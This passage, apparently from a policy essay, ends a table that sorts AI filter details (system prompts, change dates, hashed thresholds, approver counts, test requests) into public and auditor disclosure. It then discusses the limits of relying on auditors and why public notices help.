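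|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes, except details that would help people bypass safeguards | All of it |
| Date and general purpose of a filter change | Yes, after a short delay if the change is urgent | Immediately |
| Thresholds, word lists and classifier weights | Only a hash with a secret random number | On request |
| Names of the people who approved a change | No, but publish how many approved it | Yes |
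| Test requests | No | Yes, under strict access rules |

The main objection to this arrangement is that people must trust the auditor instead of the company. An auditor that depends on one large client may be reluctant to embarrass it, and a regulator may lack the staff to examine hundreds of filter changes. Public prompts and dated notices help guard against both problems, because a user who sees a change in behaviour with no matching notice can ask the company, the auditor and the press about it.
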